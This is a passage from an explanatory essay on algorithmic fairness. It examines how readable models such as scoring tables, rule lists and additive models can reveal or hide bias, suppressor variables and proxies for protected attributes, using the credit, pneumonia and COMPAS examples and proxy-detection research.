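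A classifier is biased if changing only protected features would change at least one of its decisions. Darwiche and Hirth prove that this happens exactly when at least one decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. Suppose {high income, man} is a sufficient reason for approving a loan. A sufficient reason contains nothing superfluous, so high income alone doesn't guarantee approval, and the classifier must refuse someone with a high income. That person must be a woman, because every man with a high income is approved, so changing only her sex on the form would get her the loan. Conversely, suppose two people differ only in sex and get different decisions. A sufficient reason that left out sex would apply to both people and guarantee them the same decision, so every sufficient reason for either decision must contain sex.

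The two versions of the table have the same rows and weights and differ only in the cut-off, which makes a row harmless in one and discriminatory in the other. A list of features, even with their weights, therefore isn't enough to apply the theorem. A person can apply it by hand to a table with three rows, but the theorem doesn't require a short model. Darwiche and Hirth apply it to classifiers that software has translated into logical circuits, which is possible for some neural networks. One decision may have exponentially many sufficient reasons, but for suitable circuits their method captures all of them in time proportional to the circuit's size.

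### A credit table with a row for women

Langlade and colleagues present a scoring system that predicts whether a credit card customer will default on the next payment. They trained it on a public dataset of card holders, and it is 80% accurate on people outside the training data.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Late with the most recent payment | 5 |
| Late with the payment before that | 5 |
| Late with the payment five months before the most recent | 2 |
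| High payment amount in the earliest month on record | 2 |
| University education | 2 |
| Female | 2 |
| Starting total | −10 |

The table predicts default if the total is above zero. A man who was late with his last two payments and has no other points totals zero, so the table predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record totals two, so it predicts that she will default. In the theorem's terms, {late, late, female} is a sufficient reason for predicting default, and the table is biased.

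Anyone with the table can work through the 32 combinations of answers to the other five rows and find that sex decides the prediction in seven. One is the case above. In the other six, the customer was late with one of the last two payments and has two of the three remaining two-point items.

The table also invites a question about relevance, since it isn't obvious why a university education should count against someone. Reading can raise this question but not answer it. Nor does reading reveal how many customers fall into the seven combinations. In the training data the table predicted default for women 4.6 percentage points more often than for men, but part of that gap could come from differences in payment records. (Langlade and colleagues also found that tables of nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in how they treat women, which comes up in "What can a short list of features hide?")

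### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known success of readable models involves a feature that everyone would agree is relevant. In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, in the hope that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

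The project was also testing a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

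The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, for example by removing the feature and retraining, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead and accepted the loss of accuracy.

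Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which records 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. They fitted an additive model with 46 graphs and 10 heat maps. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an opaque method that averages many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The heart rate graph had a gap because hospital staff had entered every rate between 40 and 120 as zero, meaning "normal".

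An additive model is easy to repair. A developer can delete the asthma graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other graphs. However, the developer has to use medical knowledge to set the new graph's height, since most asthmatics in the data had received intensive care.

A list of inputs would have exposed none of this, because asthma is relevant to pneumonia and the problem shows only in the direction of its effect. Readers also needed some medical knowledge to notice the problem, because the graph looks no different from a correct one. One readable model can also leave out effects that another shows. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on this work, reports that the rule-based system of the 1990s produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so those effects went unnoticed until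 the additive model displayed them.

Whether the asthma graph is an error depends on what the model is meant to predict. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care wants to know what would happen without it. As with the algorithm that predicted health costs, the same calculation is right for one purpose and dangerous for another, and a reader can't tell the purpose from the graphs.

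### A rule list for rearrest

Angelino and colleagues used CORELS to challenge the proprietary risk tool COMPAS. Their data, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected, covered defendants in Broward County who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Of 7,214 records, 6,907 were complete. The label was whether the person faced a new criminal charge within two years, and 46% did. CORELS produced this list:

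1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In tests on people outside the training data, lists like this one averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%. The difference is well within the variation between tests. COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, so the comparison is strong evidence that most of those questions add nothing to accuracy, at least for this label and county.

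Rudin (2018) reprints the list in an influential essay, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and describes it as "involving only age and number of past crimes", though a table in the same essay describes gender as optional. The first rule also uses sex, and for people aged 18 to 20 with three or fewer prior offences, sex alone determines the prediction. This mismatch is a good reason to check the rule itself instead of relying on a summary, even one by an expert who helped create the algorithm.

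Oddly, the list also predicts a new charge for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. The essay contains no evidence that the younger woman is a lower risk. More likely, the penalty on length outweighed the benefit of adding a rule for a small group.

The developers could have left sex out of the model. When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it produced a list of two rules, which predict a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. They report that this list, too, was about as accurate as COMPAS.

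Angelino and colleagues also offered race as an input, and none of the best lists used it. By the missing-feature result, changing only a defendant's race could not change those lists' predictions. Yet the lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted new charges for Black defendants much more often than for White defendants. They point out that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on average, 4.4 compared with 2.6. Reading a list shows how such differences would affect its predictions, but finding the differences requires the data. The concerns about policing in the previous section also raise the question of whether it is fair to count prior offences.

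### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations attached. She calls a model opaque, or a black box, if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if it is secret. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret; its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it.

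Rudin starts with her finding that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as age or income. Many developers assume that a readable model must predict less well, which she calls a myth for this kind of data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and fitting the model again. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model did just as well and won a prize.

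Rudin also gives a reason to expect this pattern elsewhere. Because data are finite, many different models may predict almost equally well. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. She presents this as a theory about why good readable models might exist, and it doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem.

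The case against explanations is partly logical. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. So a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that matches 90% of the model's predictions is wrong about the other 10%. Even an explanation that gets every prediction right may rely on features that the model never uses. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, but Rudin objects that this didn't show COMPAS itself used race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history. Other explanations leave out too much. An image classifier's "saliency map" highlights the part of a picture that affects the result, but Rudin shows nearly identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

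Her remaining points are practical. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who could read the model would know to consider it separately. Long questionnaires also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, more than half of 130-question forms will contain an error. Short models reduce this problem but don't remove it. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials have miscalculated a fully public nine-factor score in serious criminal trials.

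Rudin acknowledges several obstacles. Companies can charge for a secret model but would struggle to sell a three-line rule. Finding a good sparse model can be computationally hard, and deciding what counts as readable takes expertise in the subject. For images, a short list of pixels would be meaningless. She therefore suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

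Much of this argument is persuasive for lending and criminal justice, where the data are usually structured. But the claim about accuracy depends on which readable model a developer tries. In the 1990s pneumonia project, logistic regression performed far worse than the neural network on one dataset, and methods for fitting accurate additive models came later. More importantly, the argument supports preferring readable models but doesn't imply that they use only legitimate evidence. Angelino and colleagues, including Rudin, say it isn't clear that their own rule lists are fair. They claim only that fairness is much easier to debate when everyone can see the model.

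### Why a weight can mislead

That debate can go wrong if people assume that a large weight marks a feature as informative about the target. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a small counterexample. The target Y is either +1 or −1, and there are two features:

X₁ = Y + noise
X₂ = noise

The noise is the same in X₁ and X₂ and is unrelated to Y. X₂ alone predicts Y no better than guessing. The best model is still X₁ − X₂, because the noise cancels and leaves exactly Y. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a classifier that uses only X₁ is right about 69% of the time, while one that uses both features is always right.

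X₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, though it says nothing about the target itself. The effect doesn't depend on perfect cancellation. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂.

With c = 0.8, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor, which carries no information about the target, gets 1.6 times the weight of the informative feature. If the noise is uncorrelated, the suppressor gets zero weight.

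*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would compare each patient's blood pressure with what is normal for their age, so it would give age a weight. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from that weight that older people are more likely to have the disease, but deleting age as irrelevant would make the model worse.

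Haufe and colleagues argue that models considered interpretable, including linear, additive and sparse ones, share this problem with explanations of opaque models. Sparsity leaves fewer features to investigate, but those with non-zero weights may still be uninformative. If the two features were independent, the weights 1 and −1 would instead mean that the model was combining two separate pieces of evidence about the target. To tell these situations apart, a reader needs to know how the features relate to each other and to the target, which the model doesn't show.

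Suppressors are awkward when they are protected attributes. For example, a hiring test might underrate women by ten points in a population where men and women are equally able. To measure ability, an employer should add ten points to women's scores. The resulting table has a prominent row for sex, and changing only the sex on a form changes the score, so the no-forbidden-input claim is false for this table. Yet its totals are unrelated to sex, and deleting the row would put every woman ten points behind an equally able man. Haufe and colleagues point out that, more generally, a weight on a protected attribute may serve only to remove that attribute's influence. The law may still forbid such a correction, but an auditor should know that the weight is correcting a bias.

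We can't tell from the credit table why women get two points. Women in the training data may have defaulted more often than men with the same record, or the row may correct for some difference in what the other rows measure.

Whether a suppressor is relevant also depends on the definition of relevance. By the statistical standard in the previous section, X₂ is relevant because it improves the prediction for someone who already knows X₁. Wilming and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target by itself. Neither definition is wrong, so a developer who claims that "every feature is relevant to repayment" should say which one applies.

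Data can help identify suppressors. In 2014, Haufe and others proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the example, the output X₁ − X₂ equals Y, so the covariance is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, and the suppressor disappears from the list of important features. These covariances describe the population, though, and someone checking the no-forbidden-input claim still needs the original weights, which show that the output depends heavily on X₂.

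### Inputs that come from another model

Reading a model also doesn't show how its inputs were produced. Suppose the lender replaces the row for missed payments with one that gives a point for a credit score above 700. The new table is just as short and easy to check, but the credit score comes from another company's model. If that model uses an applicant's neighbourhood, the lender's decisions will depend on it too, even though neighbourhood doesn't appear in the table.

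The missing-feature result still holds if the credit score is fixed, since changing only the neighbourhood on the lender's form would change nothing. In reality, though, a different neighbourhood could produce a different score. To account for this in a proof, an auditor would have to analyse the lender's model and the one that produces the score as a single rule. The Austrian phone customer in the previous section was in a similar position, since she could have learned very little about Dun & Bradstreet's assessment from the operator's own rule.

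A sparse model's inputs may also depend on a person's judgment that the model does not show. Rudin traces scoring systems back to a table that the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised in 1928 to predict which prisoners would violate parole. The table was short and anyone could add up the points, some of which went to prisoners who were "recent immigrants" or "ne'er-do-wells". A reader could object to the use of immigration from the table alone, but would have had to ask whoever decided which prisoners were ne'er-do-wells to find out what that category measured.

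## Can permitted features stand in for a protected attribute?

Reading a model can prove that an applicant's sex isn't one of its features, but those features may still reveal it. Fairness through unawareness requires deleting the sex column, which often leaves the same information in other columns.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) uses the term "redundant encoding" for cases where permitted features reveal a protected attribute. In its example, a company deletes two Facebook fields, one for a user's sex and one for the sex the user is interested in. Years of online activity would almost certainly still reveal that some users are gay. Even if nobody at the company knows about these encodings, they can have discriminatory effects.

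### What a model learns after the deletion

Deleting a column also changes what the model learns from the others. Suppose a measure of repayment, Y, follows the formula

Y = X + 2Z + noise,

where X is a permitted feature and Z is 1 for men and 0 for women. A linear model trained on both features gives X a weight of 1. If the developer deletes Z, the weight on X becomes

1 + 2 · Cov(X, Z) / Var(X).

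If X is unrelated to sex, the covariance is zero and the weight stays at 1. But suppose that half of the applicants are men, that X is one unit higher for men on average, and that its variance is 1. The covariance is then 0.25 and the weight rises to 1.5. A third of that weight comes from X's correlation with sex. Someone reading the model sees only the 1.5 and can't tell how much of it reflects X's own connection with repayment.

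The developer could avoid this by training the model with sex included and then entering the same value of Z for every applicant. The weight on X would stay at 1. However, this requires collecting data on sex, which a policy of unawareness leaves out.

### Predicting sex and race from the remaining features

Researchers can measure how much the remaining features reveal about a deleted attribute by training a second model to predict it from them. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* with Adult, a dataset of US census records often used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. After they removed sex and marital status, their best model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.94, which means that given a random man and a random woman, it could tell which was the man 94% of the time.

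Part of this result is trivial, because Adult also has a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife". Cornacchia and colleagues therefore deleted features more thoroughly, removing sex, age, race and marital status, along with every feature correlated above 0.35 with any of them. That left education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Three models still predicted sex from these six features with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.80. Their accuracy was about 75%, compared with 68% for always guessing "male", so their predictions about any one person were far from certain.

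The deletion made income predictions less accurate and didn't reliably make them fairer. The accuracy of the best income model fell from 87.0% to 83.8%. Seven standard models correctly identified different shares of high-earning men and high-earning women, and the deletion narrowed that gap for four of them and widened it for three.

Ceccon and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a wider range of data:

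| Data | Attribute | AUC for predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 |
| Adult | Marital status | 0.99 |
| Crime in US communities | Ethnicity | 0.98 |
| Adult | Sex | 0.93 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | Light or dark skin | 0.89 |
| German Credit | Over 25 or not | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.69 |
| US employment records | Ethnicity | 0.68 |

Deleting a protected attribute's column can leave a little or a lot of information about the attribute in the other features, so a developer has to measure what remains for each dataset. The X-rays have no such column to delete.

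This information matters most when the labels are biased. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of women's favourable labels in Adult to unfavourable ones, the gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women whom the model identified rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. The same change for the disadvantaged ethnic group in the employment records left the gap at 5 points. A model can learn to treat a group differently only if its inputs distinguish that group from others. The datasets differ in other ways too, but when the researchers removed the strongest predictors of the attribute one at a time, the biased labels did less harm as the attribute became harder to predict.

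### Having the information and using it

Showing that a model's inputs reveal a protected attribute does not prove that the model uses that information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well someone could recreate a protected attribute from a feature, and proxy use is how much the feature affects the model's predictions. For example, a photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, but not every face recognition system uses that information in a way that disadvantages a racial group.

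*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a bank that knows its applicants' postcodes. Two of the areas are mostly White and two are mostly Black. If the bank approves only people from the two White areas, it is using postcode in place of race. If it approves only people from one White area and one Black area, it is not using postcode that way, even though it could have worked out most applicants' race from their postcodes.

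A bank could also disguise its use of race. Suppose it approves only keen applicants from the White areas and, from the Black areas, only people with little interest in a loan. If half of each group is keen, approval rates are equal, just as they are under the rule that mixes the areas. An auditor who sees only approval rates by race can't tell the two rules apart, but one who can read the rule will find the step that sorts people by area. Datta and colleagues therefore define proxy use as a step in the calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output.

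This is a real advantage of readable models, though the auditor still needs data, because the rule doesn't show who lives in each area.

Proxy use is harder to detect from outside the model. Cornacchia and colleagues took people whom an income model had classed as low earners and altered their details until the model classed them as high earners. They then checked whether the alterations also changed a second model's prediction of each person's sex. For the most accurate income model, that prediction changed about 70 percentage points more often for women than for men. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the income model was using sex. Longer working hours, for instance, may raise a person's predicted income for good reasons and also make the person look more like a typical man in the data.

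Finding a proxy also doesn't determine how to fix it. Datta and colleagues removed sex from the Adult dataset and trained a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions. Its first question, about relationship status, was a strong proxy for sex. They used software to repair the tree until no step exceeded their limits on association and influence. The software replaced a lower question, about education, with a fixed answer. This made the relationship question less influential, but it remained at the top of the tree.

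### Proxies in a linear model

A proxy can also consist of several features that look harmless individually. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define proxy use so that it covers this case. They consider a linear model

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

and define a component of it as any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

where each α is between 0 and 1. A component can thus include all of a term, part of it or none of it. They measure two things about each component:

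Association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) · Var(Z))

Influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

Association is the squared correlation between the component and the protected attribute Z, and ranges from 0 to 1. Influence measures how much the component varies between people relative to how much the whole score varies. The model has proxy use if some component has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ, where the auditor chooses both thresholds.

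Suppose a lender knows the standard price of each applicant's car insurance and the price the insurer actually charged, and the insurer adds $100 for men. Half the applicants are men. Let Z be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let U be the standard price in hundreds of dollars, which is independent of sex and has a variance of 4. The lender's features are

X₁ = U + Z (the price charged)
X₂ = U (the standard price)
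W = a measure of payment history, independent of the rest, with a variance of 1

and its score is X₁ − X₂ + W.

An auditor who checks each column separately will find little association with Z. Z has a variance of 0.25, so the squared correlation between X₁ and Z is 0.25² / (4.25 × 0.25), or about 0.06. For X₂ it is 0. But X₁ − X₂ is exactly Z, so this component has an association of 1. The whole score is Z + W, so it gives every man an extra point, although none of its three short rows lists sex. The score's variance is 1.25, so the component's influence is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

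The standard price works like the suppressor variables in the previous section, except that it uncovers the applicant's sex. The example also shows why influence can exceed 1. The price charged has an influence of 3.4 by itself because most of its variation cancels out in the full score.

A model has infinitely many components, so nobody can check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues instead search for the α values that give the most influential component whose association is at least ε. They search twice, once for positive correlations with Z and once for negative ones. If the greatest influence is below δ, the model has no proxy at those thresholds. The exact problem can be hard to solve, so they also give an approximation that replaces influence with an upper bound, which makes it a second-order cone program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve quickly. The approximation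 never misses a proxy, but it can flag components that aren't proxies.

A readable linear model and suitable data can therefore rule out a class of proxies, including combinations of features. But the guarantee covers only correlation with the score, so it can miss a proxy when a classifier applies a cut-off to that score. Suppose the score is 0 for every woman, +1 for half of the men and −1 for the other half. This score is uncorrelated with sex, but a lender that approved everyone above ½ would approve half the men and no women. For classifiers, Datta and colleagues use mutual information, a measure of association that would detect this pattern.

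### Results on two law-enforcement datasets

Yeom and colleagues tested their method on the Strategic Subject List, a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting as a victim or perpetrator. It had eight inputs, including age, arrests for violent offences and gang membership, and its creator said it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination. The researchers didn't have the model, so they fitted a linear model to the published scores of 290,085 people. This linear model explained about 80% of the variation in the scores.

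The linear copy contained only weak proxies for race. Among components with an association with race of at least 0.02, the highest influence was 0.23. It fell to 0.11 when the minimum association was 0.03, and to below 0.01 when the minimum was 0.05. This is fairly good evidence about the linear copy, but the part of the original model that the copy didn't reproduce could still contain a proxy.

The other dataset, Communities and Crimes, covers 1,994 US communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the variables that measured race directly and trained a linear model on the remaining 90 to predict rates of violent crime. Their protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and White residents. Its association was 0.48 with actual crime rates and 0.65 with the model's predictions, so the model exaggerated the association in the data.

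The strongest association between any single input and the protected attribute was 0.73. A component that combined 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34, so checking each input separately would have understated how well the inputs can stand in for the attribute. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, but other terms cancelled most of its variation.

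The model with eight inputs did much better than the one with 90, but this doesn't show that sparsity was the reason, because the two models predict different things about different populations. Even two inputs can make a perfect proxy, as they did in the insurance example.

### Exempt inputs and resolving variables

This definition of proxy use is strict because it counts the whole model as one of its own components, with an influence of 1. Any difference between groups' average scores is therefore proxy use at some threshold. If men and women in the loan example had different payment records on average, even a score based only on missed payments could count as proxy use.

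Yeom and colleagues therefore let the auditor declare one input exempt, meaning that the model may use it even if it is associated with the protected attribute. They excuse a proxy if it meets two conditions:

- The component stops being a proxy when the exempt input is removed.
- The component's association with the protected attribute isn't much higher than that of the exempt input alone.

The insurance example shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose the lender declares the price charged exempt. Removing it from the component X₁ − X₂ leaves only the standard price, which isn't a proxy, so the component meets the first condition. But the component fails the second, because its association is 1, compared with 0.06 for the price charged.

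In the Chicago data, Yeom and colleagues exempted gang membership, the input most strongly associated with both race and sex. Every component that still counted had an association with race below 0.033. They justify the exemption by arguing that gang membership is a plausible cause of involvement in violent crime. Someone who distrusted the way police decide who belongs to a gang could reject this argument, and the same components would count again. The mathematics works equally well for either choice. (By contrast, exempting any one variable in Communities and Crimes made little difference, because related variables formed proxies that were nearly as strong.)

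Other researchers make the exemption depend on causes. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) compares an applicant's hair colour with their credit rating. Race affects both. The paper assumes that hair colour predicts repayment only because it indicates race, while a credit rating still predicts repayment once the lender knows the applicant's race. Many people would accept a decision based on the credit rating but not one based on hair colour.

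*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* calls a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Its example is a study of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a lower share of women than men overall, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher admission rate. If choice of department is a resolving variable, it explains the overall gap. Someone who thinks that the university steered women towards competitive departments, or gave the departments they preferred too few places, might not accept choice of department as resolving.

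The paper describes two views of the causal paths from a protected attribute to a decision. A sceptic treats every path as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, while someone with the benevolent view accepts every path unless it passes through a variable that people have labelled a proxy. They can therefore disagree about any unclassified variable in the same causal diagram.

Deleting a variable may not remove its influence, even when everyone agrees that it is a proxy. Suppose that attending a certain college raises a person's income by $5,000, and that a lender decides the college shouldn't affect its decisions. The lender's score is income in thousands of dollars. Without a row for the college, its graduates still get five extra points through their incomes. To keep the college from affecting the total, the lender would have to add a row for it that subtracts five points.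 The lender would also have to know the college's causal effect on income. The raw income difference between graduates and other people would be a biased estimate of that effect if family background affects both college attendance and income.

All of these methods require a judgement about relevance. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes labelling variables as proxies or resolving variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls". Datta and colleagues build the judgement into their definition as an "oracle", a person or body that decides whether the use of each proxy the software finds is acceptable. When they trained a decision tree on Japanese credit data, the tree used whether the applicant was jobless, which was associated with sex. They suggest that a lender could justify this use because joblessness bears on creditworthiness.

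### Features that predict only because of the group

Some definitions are meant to reduce this reliance on judgement by taking into account why a feature is predictive. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes that narrower definitions of a proxy often compare how closely a feature is related to a protected class with how well it predicts the target. Weerts and colleagues describe a definition by the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who count a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the target because of a causal link between the protected attribute and the target. If women drive more safely and are more likely to work part-time, an insurer that uses part-time work to predict claims is using a proxy for sex. But if an employer judges applicants' qualifications by their vocabulary, and education affects both vocabulary and religious belief, vocabulary isn't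 a proxy for religion under this definition, even though using it may put religious applicants at a disadvantage.

Under such a definition, the same feature can be a proxy for one target and not for another. Applying the definition also requires knowing what causes what, which is rarely possible from data alone. Statisticians use a simpler check, based on the change in weights described earlier. They fit a regression with and without the protected attribute and see how much the weight on a permitted feature changes. A large change suggests that the feature was standing in for the attribute.

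The result can depend heavily on how the auditor calculates the margin of error. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applied this check to prices quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The standard formula flagged none of them. It overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. The corrected formula found a statistically significant shift for all 34 insurers, and for 16 of them the shift also exceeded the threshold for concern. The data covered zip codes instead of individual customers and used estimates of race, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

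### A test for values that reveal group membership

Lenders have to screen hundreds of features with little guidance. US law has no clear test for proxies, according to Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025). *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews, reports that lenders vary widely in how they test for discrimination.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that is meant to make this screening consistent. It measures proxy capacity and doesn't consider how a model uses the feature. Instead of averaging over everyone, it looks for any region of a feature, meaning a value or range of values, where members of a protected group are concentrated. It flags the feature if the group's share in some region is at least

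T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is a Bayes factor chosen by the lender. A Bayes factor of 19 means the values in the region are 19 times as common among members of the group as among everyone else. With B = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half of applicants and about 0.37 for a group that makes up 3%. If the lender used 0.95 for both groups, it would flag a feature for the smaller group only if the Bayes factor reached about 614.

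Sharma uses an artificial feature with a small pocket of group members in the middle of its range to show why averages can mislead. Even when group members made up over 90% of that pocket, the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02. The new test measured the pocket at 0.91, above the group's threshold of 0.826. But the test is somewhat conservative, probably because it allows for sampling error. Features designed to lie exactly on the threshold scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on average.

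On the Adult data, with a Bayes factor of 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged private household service, where 94% of workers were women. Occupation was one of the six features that Cornacchia and colleagues kept after their thorough deletion, which may help explain why they could still predict sex. For race, the test flagged countries of birth such as Haiti, China and Vietnam.

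Choosing B means judging how much information a feature may reveal about a protected attribute. In Californian census data, Sharma used a Bayes factor of 3 and flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race alone". People in this category made up 11.7% of the population but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold. With a Bayes factor of 19, the threshold would have been about 72% and education would not have been flagged. Sharma suggests setting B by reference to features that people already accept, such as credit scores.

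Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A second model calculates a correction from the applicant's other features and adds it to the flagged one. On the Californian data, a neural network's corrections reduced how much education revealed about race and, at three settings, kept between 51% and 89% of the predictive benefit of including education. The adjustment makes the model less transparent, because the number in a row labelled "education" would also depend on the applicant's other features.

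US lenders often don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates understate the concentrations that the test is meant to detect. In one of Sharma's examples, the group's true share of a region is 95% but appears to be only 86%. A lender can lower the threshold to compensate, but this correction fails if the tested feature, such as a zip code, is also an input to the estimate.

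Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents on some of them. The experiments use public and artificial data, so other researchers can check the main results. Nobody has yet shown how well the test works on a lender's own applications.

The test's main limitation, which Sharma acknowledges, is that it examines one feature at a time. Both insurance prices in the earlier example would pass if the threshold were a Bayes factor of 19. If standard prices follow a normal distribution, men make up about 71% of the applicants in the top tenth of prices charged, far below the 95% needed to fail the test. They make up half of the applicants at every standard price. A lender could therefore show that each price passes and still use a score that subtracts one from the other.

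## What can a short list of features hide?

The proxy tests above examine the features a model uses. A sparse model also leaves features out, which affects both what a reader sees and how well the model works for different groups. A table may have no row for race because race makes no difference to the outcome, or because other rows already account for the difference.

### A sparse and a dense model of the same data

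In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of fitting additive models, which add up one graph per feature. One was the explainable boosting machine, which is fitted by cycling through all the features in turn. They also made a version that, at each step, updates whichever feature reduces the error most. The standard method spreads effects over many features, producing a dense model, while the altered one concentrates them in a few, producing a sparse model.

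Both methods could use race and sex. On the COMPAS records of defendants in Broward County, the sparse model had an AUC of 0.745 and the dense model 0.743. On the Adult census data, the figures were 0.928 and 0.930. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. But the sparse models' graphs for race and sex were flat or nearly flat, while the dense models' showed much larger effects.

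Moderate sparsity was enough to produce this contrast. Chang and colleagues measured density by reducing a model to its baseline, then adding its graphs back, most useful first, to see how quickly the error fell. On their scale, an extremely sparse model scores close to 0 and a dense one close to 50. The two COMPAS models scored 17.0 and 18.3.

We can't use accuracy to decide which graph to believe. A third additive model, built from smooth curves called splines, showed a strong effect of race on the COMPAS data and was about as accurate as the other two. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which model is causally correct. They recommend the dense model for the narrower purpose of alerting people to possible biases so that they can investigate.

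### How a sparse fit moves an effect

Their explanation is that a sparse fit can shift the effect of race onto correlated features, such as zip code. Something similar happens when a developer deletes the race column, but a sparse fit can do this even when that column is still in the data.

Suppose an outcome follows the formula

Y = X + 0.4Z + noise,

where Z is 1 for men and 0 for women. Half the people are men, X has a variance of 1, and X is one unit higher for men on average. If a method fits X first, X gets a weight of 1.1 because it picks up part of the effect of sex. That one feature already accounts for 97.6% of the variation that X and Z could explain together. A method that adds a feature only for a noticeable gain may stop there. The finished model has no term for sex, although a man and a woman with the same X differ by 0.4 on average. A method that has to consider sex on every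 round would end up close to the true weights of 1 and 0.4.

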